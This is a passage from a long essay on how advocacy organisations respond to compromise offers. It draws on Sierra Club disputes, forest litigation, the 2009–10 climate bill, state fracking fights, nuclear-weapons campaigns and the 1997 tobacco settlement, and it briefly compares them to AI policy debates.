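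Brower had not consistently defended Glen Canyon, though. He embarrassed the Bureau of Reclamation before Congress with evaporation figures that also showed a dam at Glen Canyon would be a reasonable substitute for one at Echo Park. Axios' *When conservationists chose Dinosaur National Monument over Glen Canyon* (2025) reports that he even suggested making the Glen Canyon dam taller.

The project became law on April 11, 1956, which *Echo Park Dam Proposal Is Defeated* (Floyd, 2023) gives as the date of the conservationists' victory. The government built a 710-foot dam at Glen Canyon, and its reservoir, Lake Powell, flooded the canyon. Brower later called the dam the country's most regretted environmental mistake, according to the Glen Canyon Institute's *Colorado River Compact of 1922*. Congress also repeatedly declined to fund the works meant to protect Rainbow Bridge, and water entered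 the monument. In 1973 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had in effect suspended the Rainbow Bridge provision by withholding the money.

The government had planned a dam at Glen Canyon all along, and the conservationists stopped opposing a bill that already contained it. People often remember this as a trade of one canyon for another, but the historian Mark Harvey warns in the abstract of *Echo Park, Glen Canyon, and the Postwar Wilderness Movement* (1991) that Glen Canyon's later fame has confused accounts of its part in the debate. The conservationists conceded nothing from their full demand, which was to keep dams out of Dinosaur and the parks. They had never made Glen Canyon part of that demand, because it lay outside the park system and few of them had seen it. Their durability was therefore high, and if they made a mistake, it was in what they had asked for.

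### Diablo Canyon

Ten years later the club had about 38,000 members and a national reputation. The utility Pacific Gas and Electric had bought 1,121 acres of Nipomo Dunes, on the central California coast, for a nuclear power station, and the club wanted the dunes to become a state park. *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985* (Schrepfer, 1992) describes how the club's president, William Siri, and a small group called Conservation Associates negotiated privately with the company. Siri was a biophysicist who thought nuclear power was safe. The company agreed verbally to make the dunes available for a park if the club would commit to Diablo Canyon, a few miles up the coast, as the site for the reactors.

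Most of the directors first heard about the talks at their May 1966 meeting. Siri and a local club leader, Kathy Jackson, described Diablo as a "treeless slot", although Jackson later admitted to Siri that she had only walked along the coast at its mouth. Brower asked for more time. The board accepted the site by nine votes to one with two abstentions, on condition that the plant did not harm marine life, that its power lines avoided part of another canyon, and that its pollution and radiation stayed within licensed limits. Only two directors had seen Diablo, according to the account the Sierra Club (1967) sent to members the following February.

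That issue of the club's magazine printed the arguments for both sides. Siri and the photographer Ansel Adams defended the deal, arguing that the dunes were more worth protecting, that the company had already ruled out ten other sites, and that California would need the electricity. An inland plant would have lost more than 180,000 acre-feet of water a year to evaporation, in a state already short of water. They also argued that the club would lose credibility if it broke an agreement.

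The opponents answered that the company had made no binding promise to spare the dunes and that another firm planned a conveyor belt across them. They published photographs of Diablo's wooded interior, including a live oak with a 123-foot span. They also objected that the evidence on marine life consisted of a three-day count of abalone. If they were right about the count, the board had done little checking before accepting that its own red line on marine life was met.

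Opponents of the deal included both volunteers and staff. Frederick Eissler, a schoolteacher and director, cast the only vote against it. Martin Litton, a director who was travel editor of *Sunset* magazine, had missed the meeting and called the vote "fraudulently obtained". Brower joined them after seeing Litton's photographs, and staff members' names headed the petition for a ballot. The petition needed only about 50 signatures, roughly 0.2% of the membership, to force the first member vote on a board decision in the club's 75 years. The board rewrote the question to ask members to reaffirm both the protection of the dunes and the choice of Diablo.

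Members backed the board in April 1967 by 11,341 votes to 5,225 (68.5%). But a year later they elected four candidates from a slate sympathetic to Brower, which gave opponents of the plant control of the board. In December 1968 the new board resolved to oppose any power plant at or near Diablo Canyon and asked the members to endorse the change.

About 75% of Sierra Club voters rejected the new policy of opposing the plant, by 30,579 votes to 10,346 (Sierra Club, 1969). Brower, who had taken leave to stand for the board, came sixth in a contest for five seats. The same voters approved an increase in their dues by about four to one, which suggests that they were angry with one faction rather than with the club.

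Schrepfer attributes the 1967 result mainly to members' desire to protect the club's integrity and credibility, rather than to their being more willing than staff to compromise. Some leaders who disliked the deal defended it for the same reason. Michael McCloskey, the club's conservation director, thought Diablo a fine area and was uncomfortable with the closed negotiations, but he also thought one should not second-guess a leader who had made a commitment in good faith. Membership control can therefore make a concession harder to reverse as well as to make, at least once the leaders have given their word.

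Schrepfer also doubts that the dispute was mainly about compromise. Brower had once recommended reactors as an alternative to dams, and at Diablo he wanted the board to go back to the company for another solution. The two sides disagreed more deeply about whether the club should accept nuclear power and continual growth in energy demand. On this reading, Siri and Eissler wanted different things, and even a much better procedure for answering offers would not have reconciled them.

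Brower resigned at the board meeting of May 3, 1969. In his *Farewell Speech* (Brower, 1969), he told the directors that he had sent them his own compromise plan, under which he might have stayed on with reduced powers, but that he did not believe he could work effectively that way. He and some of his allies then founded Friends of the Earth, which opposed nuclear power from early on.

Hirschman's theory implies that the Sierra Club should have become permanently more moderate after its hardliners left. It was more moderate for a few years, and in 1972 the board twice voted not to oppose nuclear power. But in 1974, after geologists reported a fault about two and a half miles from the Diablo reactors and federal hearings cast doubt on emergency cooling systems, the board came out against new nuclear plants. It withdrew its support for Diablo in May 1979, two months after the accident at Three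 Mile Island. The club ended up close to the position of the people who had left, though probably more because of new evidence about reactors than any internal process.

The club's membership grew by 54% between May 1967 and May 1969, when the quarrel was at its worst. The state eventually acquired dunes land for a park, and the first reactor at Diablo Canyon entered commercial operation in May 1985. Direct-action groups, which accepted no deal, did not stop the reactor, even with a 1981 blockade at which police made 1,900 arrests.

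### The ballot on logging

In the 1990s the members overruled the Sierra Club's leaders in the opposite direction. By then the club had more than half a million members and a large professional staff. A loose network of about 2,000 dissidents, the John Muir Sierrans, wanted it to demand an end to all commercial logging on federal land. The club was not responding to a single offer. Its leaders preferred milder demands because they thought a total ban was too radical and feared it would marginalise the club politically (Mother Jones, 1998).

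The dissidents collected the 1,300 signatures they needed but lost the first vote, in 1994, by 59% to 41%. They blamed the wording, which required supporters of the ban to vote "no". In 1996 they tried again with a clearer question. Two of them spent three months visiting chapters around the country (High Country News, *Sierra Club zeroes in on logging*). They won by 39,147 votes to 20,287 (The Spokesman-Review, *Sierra Club Wants Logging Ban In U.S. Forests*). That is 65.9%, slightly below the "more than 66%" in the Los Angeles Times' *Sierra Club Votes to Oppose Logging on Federal Lands*.

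| Year | Proposal before the members | Result | Share for the less compromising side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Uphold the board's acceptance of Diablo Canyon | Passed, 11,341 to 5,225 | 31.5% |
| 1969 | Oppose the Diablo Canyon plant | Failed, 10,346 to 30,579 | 25.3% |
| 1994 | End commercial logging on public land | Failed, 59% to 41% | 41% |
| 1996 | End commercial logging on federal land | Passed, 39,147 to 20,287 | 65.9% |

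Postal ballots of members therefore produced a firmer position in one dispute and a softer one in another. Turnout may be part of the reason, because an organised minority has a much better chance of winning when few other members vote. In 1969 the club had about 77,500 members and received 43,767 ballots, so more than half voted. In 1996 only about a tenth did, and the 39,147 people who voted for the logging ban were less than 7% of the membership.

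Some of the pressure came from outside. The Native Forest Council, an Oregon group that wanted an end to logging on public land, wrote in its paper, Forest Voice, that it had started the "Zero Cut" campaign and that one of its staff had worked hard to win the Sierra Club's support. If this is true, a much smaller organisation with paid staff helped to change the Sierra Club's demand through a ballot of the club's members. In the theory of capture by new members, this is a weakness of open groups, but the dissidents saw it as a way to recover the aims of the club's founder, John Muir.

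The leaders treated the vote as binding. In *The Sierra Club Replies*, published in The Christian Science Monitor, the club defended the policy and denied that it was radical. The following year, members of Congress introduced a bill to end commercial logging on federal land, but it never passed. It is hard to judge whether the staff had been right about marginalisation, because we don't know what would have happened if the club had kept the milder position.

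### Small litigating groups

The argument over logging was part of a larger dispute about how to protect forests and wildlife. Douglas Bevington's book *The Rebirth of Environmentalism* (2009) compares national organisations with what he calls grassroots biodiversity groups. He describes these groups as small and radical and judges them the "unsung heroes" of the previous twenty years, as quoted in a High Country News review of the book. The groups included the Environmental Protection Information Center (EPIC) in northern California and the Center for Biological Diversity, which began in the Southwest.

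The small groups' full demand was usually that the government obey its own laws, above all the Endangered Species Act, without exceptions for local industry. The national groups tended to ask for what they thought Congress or a friendly administration would grant. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Book Review* (2011) summarises Bevington's contrast between the small groups, which relied on aggressive lawsuits, and the national ones, which relied on political alliances and fundraising by mass mailing. Many of the small groups' founders came from the forest campaigns of Earth First!, a network known for blockades.

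The Endangered Species Act allows any citizen to sue an agency that fails to carry it out, and a judge who finds a violation can stop a timber sale. A group with one lawyer and a biologist can therefore get a result without a senator's goodwill. It also needs little money, so it can risk offending large donors, though foundations did fund some of this work and so had some influence over it. In the bargaining theories' terms, the statute gave these groups a veto, which most advocacy groups lack.

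Groups that can block a project tend to be offered deals. In 1991 a federal judge blocked timber sales across much of the range of the northern spotted owl, which lives in old forests in the Pacific Northwest. Two years later the Clinton administration, which wanted to show timber communities some goodwill, asked the environmental plaintiffs to release some of the sales. They agreed, and activists who thought they should have refused called it the "deal of shame". The plaintiffs, like their critics, were committed to protecting the forest, and they had a court order in their favour, but they conceded, partly because they feared that Congress would otherwise change the law.

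Headwaters, a redwood forest in northern California, was one of Bevington's three main cases. Activists wanted to protect about 60,000 acres owned by the Pacific Lumber Company. Under an agreement that took effect in 1999, the federal and Californian governments bought roughly 7,500 acres for $380 million, and the company got approval to log much of its other land under a conservation plan. EPIC rejected the agreement as far too small. With the Sierra Club as co-plaintiff, it challenged the state's approvals in court and won part of the case in the California Supreme Court in 2008. EPIC lost the argument over how much land to buy, but it kept its demand and later restricted what the company could do elsewhere. The lawsuit also shows that a national organisation could side with a small one.

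Bevington's other two cases were the campaign to end logging in national forests and the litigation over endangered species. He argues that the small groups won protections that the national organisations had thought unrealistic or had been slow to seek. The decline in national forest logging partly supports him. The annual cut fell from more than 12 billion board feet in the late 1980s to about 2 billion in the early 2000s, although Congress never passed a logging ban. Much of that fall followed the spotted owl rulings and came before the Sierra Club's 1996 vote, so lawsuits are a more likely cause than the club's change of policy.

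The comparison warrants caution. *Saving the World* (Terrall, 2010) describes the cases in Bevington's book as influential campaigns, so they were already successes. A study that also followed small groups which sued and lost, or closed after a few years, might find a much lower rate of success. Bevington is a sociologist, but he also ran forest programmes at Environment Now, a nonprofit that worked on the same cause, which gave him unusual access and an obvious sympathy with one side. The groups also depended on laws that others had won, such as the Endangered Species Act, which Congress passed in 1973 with the support of the established conservation organisations that the book criticises.

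The Center for Biological Diversity was a confrontational group that already had professional staff when it accepted a compromise on good terms, without giving up its wider demand. The War Resisters League's *The Rebirth of Environmentalism* calls it one of the most important new environmental groups in the country. It built up a large staff of lawyers and scientists and kept suing. In 2011 it also accepted a settlement in which the government promised decisions on 757 species and the Center agreed to limit some of its litigation for several years.

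### The climate bill of 2009–10

The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) began in 2007 as an alliance of large companies and environmental organisations, including the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. It wanted Congress to cap national carbon emissions, lower the cap over time, and let companies trade emission permits. On January 15, 2009, it published a blueprint for the law. Every company in the partnership had to be able to sign the blueprint, so the environmental members made most of their concessions while writing it, before Congress had offered them anything.

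The House bill, usually called Waxman-Markey after its sponsors, drew heavily on the blueprint. It would have cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. At the start it would have given away about 85% of the permits instead of selling them, and it removed some of the Environmental Protection Agency's existing power to regulate greenhouse gases. The House passed it on June 26, 2009, by 219 votes to 212. (Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, gives the same count but dates the vote to June 29.)

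The environmental groups in the partnership supported the bill. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth opposed it as too weak, as did Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader. Greenpeace wanted rich countries to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by 2020, and the bill's target amounted to a cut of only about 4% from that level. The critics also objected to the free permits and to the loss of the agency's powers. That loss resembles pre-emption, because the new law would have closed off another route to stricter rules.

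These critics were professional organisations, much like the groups in USCAP. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had paid staff, offices in Washington and supporters who mostly sent money, so reliance on volunteers does not explain why they refused. They did not need the agreement of any corporate partners in the negotiation. Both had also built their reputations on confrontation, and Friends of the Earth existed because of a refusal to compromise at Diablo Canyon. Their donors were therefore less likely to punish them for refusing.

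The National Wildlife Federation took a position between the groups that refused and those that accepted. It had joined the partnership but left around the time of the blueprint because it wanted stronger action, then backed the House bill as the best available start. Three companies, BP America, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar, left in February 2010 for quite different reasons, as the bill's prospects faded.

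The Senate never passed a companion bill. Harry Reid, the majority leader, gave up in July 2010 because no version could come near the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. The Environmental Protection Agency therefore kept the powers that the House bill would have removed, which the critics had wanted to preserve. Their opposition had little to do with the bill's failure, however. The decisive resistance came from Republicans and Democrats from coal and oil states.

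Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, blames the strategy of the bill's supporters. In her account, they bargained with company executives and expected moderate Republicans such as John McCain to complete the majority. But Republican politicians had by then become much more afraid of their own conservative activists, and Tea Party protesters confronted members of Congress at public meetings in the summer of 2009. The bill's supporters had few organised local members who could answer the protesters, and they hurriedly put together a public relations campaign.

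Skocpol's main comparison is with health reform, which passed the same Congress. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, had built organisations in many states before the debate began. It pressed for a government-run insurance option from the left, then supported the final law after the option was dropped. This was first-step support by a coalition with local members. Skocpol writes that compromises with willing businesses would still be necessary, but she argues that bargaining among insiders fails when no wider movement puts pressure on politicians.

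Many people who had worked on the bill gave other explanations for its failure. Some blamed the financial crisis, which had pushed the environment down most voters' list of concerns. Others blamed President Obama for putting health care first and leaving the Senate to handle the bill alone. Joe Romm, who edited the blog Climate Progress, thought Skocpol had put too little blame on Obama. She replies in her report that the two explanations contradict each other, since the first implies that the bill was hopeless and the second that it was nearly won. This is a good objection to anyone who holds both views, but either could still be right on its own.

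Skocpol's own figures and reasoning support a more damaging objection. She accepts that the 60-vote rule and regional divisions among Democrats made the failure "quite unsurprising" in one respect. Democrats briefly had 60 votes in the Senate, and all 60 supported the health bill in December 2009. Senators from coal states had a reason to break with their party over carbon that they did not have over insurance. A larger grassroots movement might have persuaded some of them, but the contrast with health reform cannot show that it would have. The case also cannot show that a stricter bill would have done better, because nobody found the votes for a weaker one.

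### Fracking in Illinois and New York

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, releases oil and gas by forcing water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. When companies began leasing land in southern Illinois around 2012, residents formed groups such as Southern Illinoisans Against Fracturing Our Environment. Their full demand was a moratorium, and most of their members were unpaid and lived near the leased land.

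The deal was a law regulating fracking in Illinois. Legislators, the attorney general's office and the oil industry negotiated it with established groups, including the Illinois Environmental Council, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the state chapter of the Sierra Club. The law required companies to test water before drilling, disclose chemicals and store waste fluid in closed tanks, and it made them presumptively liable for nearby water pollution. The established groups reasoned that fracking was already legal and a moratorium lacked the votes, so without the law, companies would drill with hardly any rules.

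The local groups had not taken part in the talks and rejected the result. Some of their members protested at the state capitol in May 2013. They argued that the endorsement of well-known environmental organisations gave legislators cover to drop the moratorium. The term "safety-washing" describes the same worry about endorsements. The bill passed by large majorities, and Governor Pat Quinn signed it on June 17, 2013.

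The drilling boom never arrived. State officials did not finish writing the detailed rules until late 2014, when the price of oil was collapsing. The state issued its first permit in 2017, and the company gave it up within months. Supporters can say that the strict rules deterred drillers, though opponents can argue that the market would have kept them away anyway. The delay in writing the rules had a somewhat similar effect to the moratorium that the local groups had failed to win.

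In New York, by contrast, Governor David Paterson ordered an environmental review in 2008, and the state would not issue permits for large-scale fracking until it was finished. Opponents wanted the state to turn this pause into a permanent ban. Well over a hundred towns passed their own bans or moratoria, and in June 2014 the state's highest court confirmed that they had the power to.

In 2012 New York Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration considered a compromise that would have allowed drilling in a few counties near the Pennsylvania border, in towns that agreed to it. The coalition New Yorkers Against Fracking rejected any such plan and continued to demand a statewide ban. The coalition included local volunteers and staff from organisations such as Food & Water Watch, a national group with a professional headquarters. Activists followed Cuomo to his public events for the next two years.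 On December 17, 2014, after a review by the state's health department, his administration announced that it would ban large-scale fracking. The state made the ban formal in 2015, and the legislature wrote it into law in 2020.

The outcomes in the two states don't prove that groups should refuse deals, because groups in New York gave up much less by refusing. Without an agreement, companies could legally drill in Illinois, whereas New York's pause stayed in place. Opponents of drilling in New York also had courts that recognised local bans, a large urban population that drank water from the region above the gas, and a governor who faced a challenge from the left in 2014. The Illinois groups that accepted a deal might well have held out in New York, and that would have been reasonable.

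### Which features of structure the cases can separate

Paid staff opposed the deal in several of these disputes and supported it in others, which contradicts the simple claim that professional groups accept deals and volunteers refuse them.

| Dispute | Inclined to accept | Inclined to refuse | Structural differences between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diablo Canyon | Volunteer directors, most voting members | Executive director, several staff, a minority of directors | More paid staff among the refusers |
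| Sierra Club logging ballot | National staff and board | Volunteer dissidents, most voting members | More paid staff among the accepters |
| Waxman-Markey | USCAP's environmental members | Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, Public Citizen | Both sides had paid staff; only the accepters had corporate partners |
| Illinois fracking law | Established state and national groups | Local volunteer groups | Pay, number of issues, location and access all differ |

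Acceptance is linked more consistently to closeness to the negotiation. The people who accepted had usually helped to write the terms, as Siri did with the utility and the Illinois groups did with the legislators. Those who refused had often learned of the terms late. This fits the theory that access makes groups more willing to settle, but the same pattern could arise because a company looking for a deal will approach the environmentalist who seems most likely to agree. Pacific Gas and Electric had good reason to prefer Siri to Eissler.

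The cases also suggest that a group's response to an offer depends partly on what happens if there is no deal. Opponents of the Echo Park dam could stop a bill, forest groups could obtain an injunction, and New York's campaigners already had a pause in place, so all of them could refuse a deal and still keep something. The Illinois volunteers and the critics of Waxman-Markey had no comparable fallback of their own making. Studies that compare organisational structures without recording these fallbacks could easily attribute a group's firmness to its members when it came from its legal position.

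Illinois's local groups were volunteer groups, worked on one issue and lived with the consequences of drilling. Any of these three features could explain why they wanted a moratorium more than a lobbyist in Chicago did. The Sierra Club ballots hold the organisation constant, but the questions, the decade and the turnout all changed between them. As in the abortion conflict, the effects of structure are also hard to separate from those of beliefs. Brower's allies took their views about nuclear power with them to Friends of the Earth, and its later firmness on the subject may owe more to those views than to how they organised it.

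## What happened in campaigns on nuclear weapons and tobacco?

American peace groups campaigned first for a halt to nuclear tests and later for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Both times politicians offered something smaller. Anti-smoking groups faced a different bargain in the 1990s, when cigarette companies proposed to accept national regulation if Congress would protect them from lawsuits. In many states the companies also lobbied for mild smoking laws that stopped cities from passing stricter ones. The nuclear offers resemble a transparency law offered to people who want a pause on AI, and the tobacco offers resemble federal AI bills that would override state law.

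### Staff and volunteers in three peace campaigns

Staff from a few established peace organisations launched all three campaigns that Kleidman compared. The Emergency Peace Campaign tried to keep the United States neutral as the Second World War approached. The test ban campaign began in 1957 with two organisations. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) lobbied and advertised, while the Committee for Nonviolent Action, a handful of pacifists with one paid employee, sailed ships into Pacific test sites and blockaded missile bases. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, which began in 1979, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their arsenals.

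Kleidman drew on interviews, earlier histories and the campaigns' archives. He had been active in the freeze campaign at local, state and national levels, which helped him see how it made decisions but gave him a stake in how people judge it. The table gives his figures for the three main organisations, with budgets in 1984 dollars.

| | Emergency Peace Campaign | SANE | Freeze Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
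| Years covered | 1936–37 | 1957–63 | 1979–86 |
| Paid staff at peak | 200 | 12 | 25 nationally, 55 in state and local groups |
| Highest annual budget | Almost $2 million | At most $760,000 | $1.3 million |
| Chapters | Almost 1,700, mostly of one or two people | 175 | 1,800 |
| Volunteers | 3,000–4,000 | 3,000–7,000 (two estimates) | 45,000–72,000 |

Kleidman found that paid staff could inhibit volunteers, replace them or help them do more, and that the mix of these effects differed between organisations. In the Emergency Peace Campaign, staff mostly replaced volunteers. Its leaders had money from wealthy Quaker families and planned to work for only two years, so they hired lobbyists and publicists and sent speakers on tour. When the national office closed, so did the chapters. But many of the staff worked for subsistence wages and meant to return to other jobs, and Kleidman regards them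 as partly volunteers.

SANE's founders had planned to lobby at a high level and do a little local outreach. People who saw its early publicity formed chapters anyway, and local leaders soon had a large say in national policy. Some staff trained and advised them. However, when Senator Thomas Dodd accused SANE in 1960 of harbouring communists, its leaders tightened membership rules and made chapters apply for charters. Many volunteers left because they thought this response was timid.

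The freeze campaign's staff did the most to encourage volunteers. In 1980 Randy Kehler, who worked for a peace centre in western Massachusetts, ran a referendum on the freeze there. It passed in 59 of 62 towns, although the region also supported Ronald Reagan for president. Activists elsewhere copied the idea, and Kehler became the campaign's national coordinator. The national office trained volunteers and employed two travelling organisers. But when leading Democrats took up the freeze, the office moved money and attention to Washington, and local groups got less help.

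Local activists in both SANE and the freeze campaign demanded more control over national decisions and got it. Michels would have expected the officials in these organisations to accumulate power instead.

Kleidman measured how many people took part, for how long and how independently. He did not measure whether the organisations kept their demands, so his findings are only indirect evidence about durability. They suggest that good organisers can win more supporters for a demand, which makes it riskier for politicians to ignore, but those supporters might still settle for less than the whole demand.

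Kleidman's account of how the campaigns began may be more relevant. The founders chose popular goals that looked winnable in a short time. Ben Senturia, the freeze campaign's political director, described the campaign to him as a "broad front door" through which new people could enter the peace movement. Pacifists who wanted complete disarmament had therefore made a large concession before any official offered them anything, much as environmental groups did when they wrote the USCAP climate blueprint.

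### From a comprehensive test ban to a partial one

SANE asked for an end to all nuclear tests. Many people joined because of fallout, the radioactive dust that atmospheric explosions spread around the world, but the leaders also saw a complete ban as a way to slow the development of new weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete ban in 1958. They suspended testing during the talks until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

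The main obstacle was inspection. Instruments outside a country could detect an explosion in its atmosphere, but an underground test could look like a small earthquake. The American government therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory. By early 1963 it had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year, while Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would allow two or three. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found SANE, carried messages between President Kennedy and Khrushchev and discussed the gap with Khrushchev in person that April.

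In July Khrushchev offered to leave underground tests out of the agreement. The three governments signed a treaty on August 5 that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but let them continue underground. SANE supported it, as did Women Strike for Peace, a loose network of volunteers with no formal membership. Cousins helped organise a citizens' committee that campaigned for ratification with the White House's encouragement. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

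This was first-step support, and the treaty's preamble named an end to all tests as a goal. How much supporters got from the treaty depended on why they had wanted a ban. Parents who had joined SANE to keep fallout out of children's milk got nearly everything they wanted, but people who wanted to stop the arms race got much less, because Kennedy reassured military leaders by promising an extensive programme of underground tests. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments did not complete a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

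SANE lost most of its capacity to press for a complete ban, though it did not renounce the demand. According to Kleidman, contributions almost stopped after the Senate ratified the treaty, and a few paid staff and a handful of chapters kept the organisation running. The treaty may not have been the only cause. Many students who left SANE moved into the civil rights and student movements, and SANE soon turned to opposing the Vietnam War.

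Circumstances explain SANE's acceptance of the treaty better than its structure does, since a staffed organisation and a volunteer network both accepted it. Neither could have blocked the treaty, and opposing it would have put them on the same side as the generals and senators who wanted to keep testing in the atmosphere. Leadership probably mattered too, since Cousins had access to both governments and, like William Siri at Diablo Canyon, endorsed terms he had helped to bring about. But no large group that wanted a complete ban seems to have campaigned against the treaty, so SANE cannot be compared with one that refused it.

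### The freeze resolution and the MX missile

The freeze campaign's full demand was that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft designed to carry them. A resolution in favour of a freeze lost in the House of Representatives by two votes in August 1982. Democrats gained seats that November, and on May 4, 1983, after more than 40 hours of debate, the House passed a new version by 278 to 149.

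This version was weaker than the campaign's demand. Opponents and wavering members had spent much of the debate on amendments, including one under which a freeze would lapse unless the two countries agreed on reductions within a reasonable, specified period. The resolution was also non-binding. It called on a president who opposed the freeze to negotiate, and it did not stop work on any weapon in the meantime.

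Twenty days later the House voted by 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new missile that could carry ten warheads. The House has 435 members, so at least 82 must have voted for both the freeze and the missile. These votes could be consistent, because the resolution asked both sides to freeze, and Democrats such as Les Aspin argued that the MX would give the Soviet Union a reason to bargain. Still, activists who had hoped the resolution would commit legislators to opposing new missiles now knew it didn't. The Senate voted to set aside a freeze measure that October.

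The campaign had backed the amended resolution and went on asking for a freeze, so strictly speaking it kept its demand, but some sympathetic critics thought it had lost control of that demand. Kleidman cites Pam Solo and David Meyer, who argued that the staff provided too little leadership after the setbacks of 1983 and 1984. In Kleidman's summary, the staff in effect let politicians lead the campaign. Meyer and the journalists Alexander Cockburn and James Ridgeway also blamed the campaign's sponsors. People close to the Democratic Party, and to businesses that Reagan's policies had hurt, became important donors, and in these critics' view this encouraged milder demands and more conventional lobbying.

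That explanation fits the theory of dependence on funders, but it is hard to test. The large donors arrived after the campaign had taken off, at about the time it first had a realistic chance of winning a vote in Congress, so either the donors or the chance of winning could have made its lobbyists more accommodating. Kleidman also points out that outside money let the national office give local groups more help.

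The resolution was weakened probably mainly because many House members wanted to support the popular freeze without giving up new weapons. The campaign's structure did little to prevent this. Its chapters were highly independent, which had helped it to grow, but volunteers who could organise a local referendum on their own had no say over what a congressman wrote into an amendment.

Structure explains more about the campaign's later decline. Some chapters could not or would not contribute to the national office, which had no way to make them. The office relied on foundations and large donors, whose gifts fell sharply after 1984. The campaign merged with SANE in 1987.

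### The tobacco settlement of 1997

By spring 1997 about 40 states had sued cigarette companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Company executives began secret talks with state attorneys general and private lawyers. Matthew Myers, general counsel of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, joined them. The Campaign was a professional single-issue group founded the year before, mainly with money from a health foundation and the American Cancer Society. According to Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001), the negotiators chose Myers as an honest broker, and he agonised over whether to take part.

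The two sides announced a deal on June 20. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, give up billboards and cartoon characters, and pay fines if teenage smoking did not fall by 60% within ten years. In return, the deal would settle the states' lawsuits and the pending class actions, make most future suits impractical, and cap what the companies could owe. Some of these terms required changes to federal law, so the deal could take effect only if Congress passed it.

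Weissman was among the harshest critics. In *The Great Tobacco Bailout*, an article for the magazine Multinational Monitor, he calculated that the payments would cost the companies about $221 billion after tax deductions, and less after accounting for the delay in paying. The fines for missing the teenage smoking targets would be little more than a nickel a pack, and a company could recover 75% of its fine by showing that it had followed the rules in good faith. He also argued that the deal would weaken the existing power of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate tobacco. He conceded, though, that the advertising limits went far beyond what campaigners had thought possible a year or two earlier. Analysts expected the resulting rise in cigarette prices to reduce smoking by 10 to 15%.

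Many groups had objected before they saw the terms. In May the American Lung Association resolved to oppose any settlement that went beyond the states' Medicaid suits. Public Citizen, the consumer group that later opposed the Waxman-Markey climate bill, objected to negotiating with the companies at all. Dozens of local organisations agreed, as did Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, a national group that specialised in local smoking laws. Campaigners from 19 countries complained that the talks ignored smokers outside the United States, where Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds sold more than two thirds of their cigarettes.

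Supporters and opponents of the deal organised separately for some months. In September 1997 the Cancer Society and ten other national organisations formed a coalition called ENACT. A January 1998 letter from ENACT (1998) to President Clinton lists the American Medical Association, the American Heart Association and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids on its letterhead. That same month more than 200 groups launched a rival coalition, Save Lives, Not Tobacco. Its announcement, *Health, Grassroots Groups to Clinton, Congress* (1998), rejected any protection for the industry from lawsuits.

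| Organisation | Type | Response to the 1997 deal | Position in early 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids | Professional, single-issue | Helped to negotiate it and supported it | Against immunity |
| American Cancer Society | Health charity with paid staff and many volunteers | Favourable, but wanted stronger penalties | Against immunity |
| American Lung Association | Health charity with paid staff and many volunteers | Opposed | Against immunity |
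| Public Citizen | Professional, multi-issue | Opposed | Against immunity |
| Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights | Single-issue, with paid staff and active members | Opposed | Against immunity |

The last column reflects a change of position by the groups that had favoured the deal. On February 17, 1998, in a letter quoted in California Healthline's *SETTLEMENT*, twenty health organisations from both sides told the leaders of Congress that they opposed immunity for "past, present or future misdeeds". The signatories included the negotiator's own organisation, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which had adopted its opponents' red line within eight months of the deal.

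### Why the deal failed

Senator John McCain's committee approved a tougher bill by 19 votes to 1. As it moved through the Senate, the companies scaled back their request from broad immunity to annual caps on payments and some limits on punitive damages. The bill's cost kept rising as its legal protection shrank, and in April 1998 the companies withdrew their support, then spent heavily on advertising against it. ENACT called the bill "the best opportunity to prevent and reduce tobacco use" in a statement that the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids published. But in June the bill's supporters failed to get the 60 votes they needed to end debate.

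Michael Pertschuk worked on cigarette warning labels as a Senate aide in the 1960s, chaired the Federal Trade Commission and later trained activists. In *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001), he argues that the leaders of the anti-smoking movement, whom he calls heroes, wasted the best opportunity they would ever have. He accepts that industry lobbying damaged McCain's bill, but says that the "killing blows" came from the movement's own leaders, according to Publishers Weekly.

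Pertschuk distinguishes two groups of opponents. Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine in San Francisco, thought the tobacco companies would win any bargain made in Washington. He preferred state and local action and wanted lawsuits to bankrupt the industry. The former surgeon general C. Everett Koop and the former FDA commissioner David Kessler wanted a federal law but kept asking for stronger terms. Either approach could end the negotiations, since the companies would leave if they expected to do better without a deal. In terms of the earlier bargaining example, the health groups raised their minimum above what the other side would grant.

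Koop and Kessler would probably have denied that they were bargaining with the industry. With the editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, they asked Congress for a law with "no deals and no trades". They thought the companies had no right to concessions in return for obeying public health rules. Meyer Koplow, a lawyer for the industry, replied that the companies would never agree to restrict their advertising without legal protection. Congress could raise cigarette taxes without their consent, but advertising limits might not survive a free speech challenge, so Congress had a reason to want their agreement. The companies also turned out to have enough allies in the Senate to block the bill.

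Pertschuk's verdict should be treated with caution. He was a friend of Myers and spent three years on a book that largely vindicates Myers. By February 1998 the moderates had joined the hardliners in opposing immunity, so a split between them can't fully explain why the bill died in June. In *The "Global Settlement" with the Tobacco Industry*, Givel and Glantz (2004) found that six years after the deal, campaigners had achieved many of its policies without it, and several that went further. FDA regulation was the main exception. Glantz was assessing his own strategy, so his verdict should be treated with as much caution as Pertschuk's.

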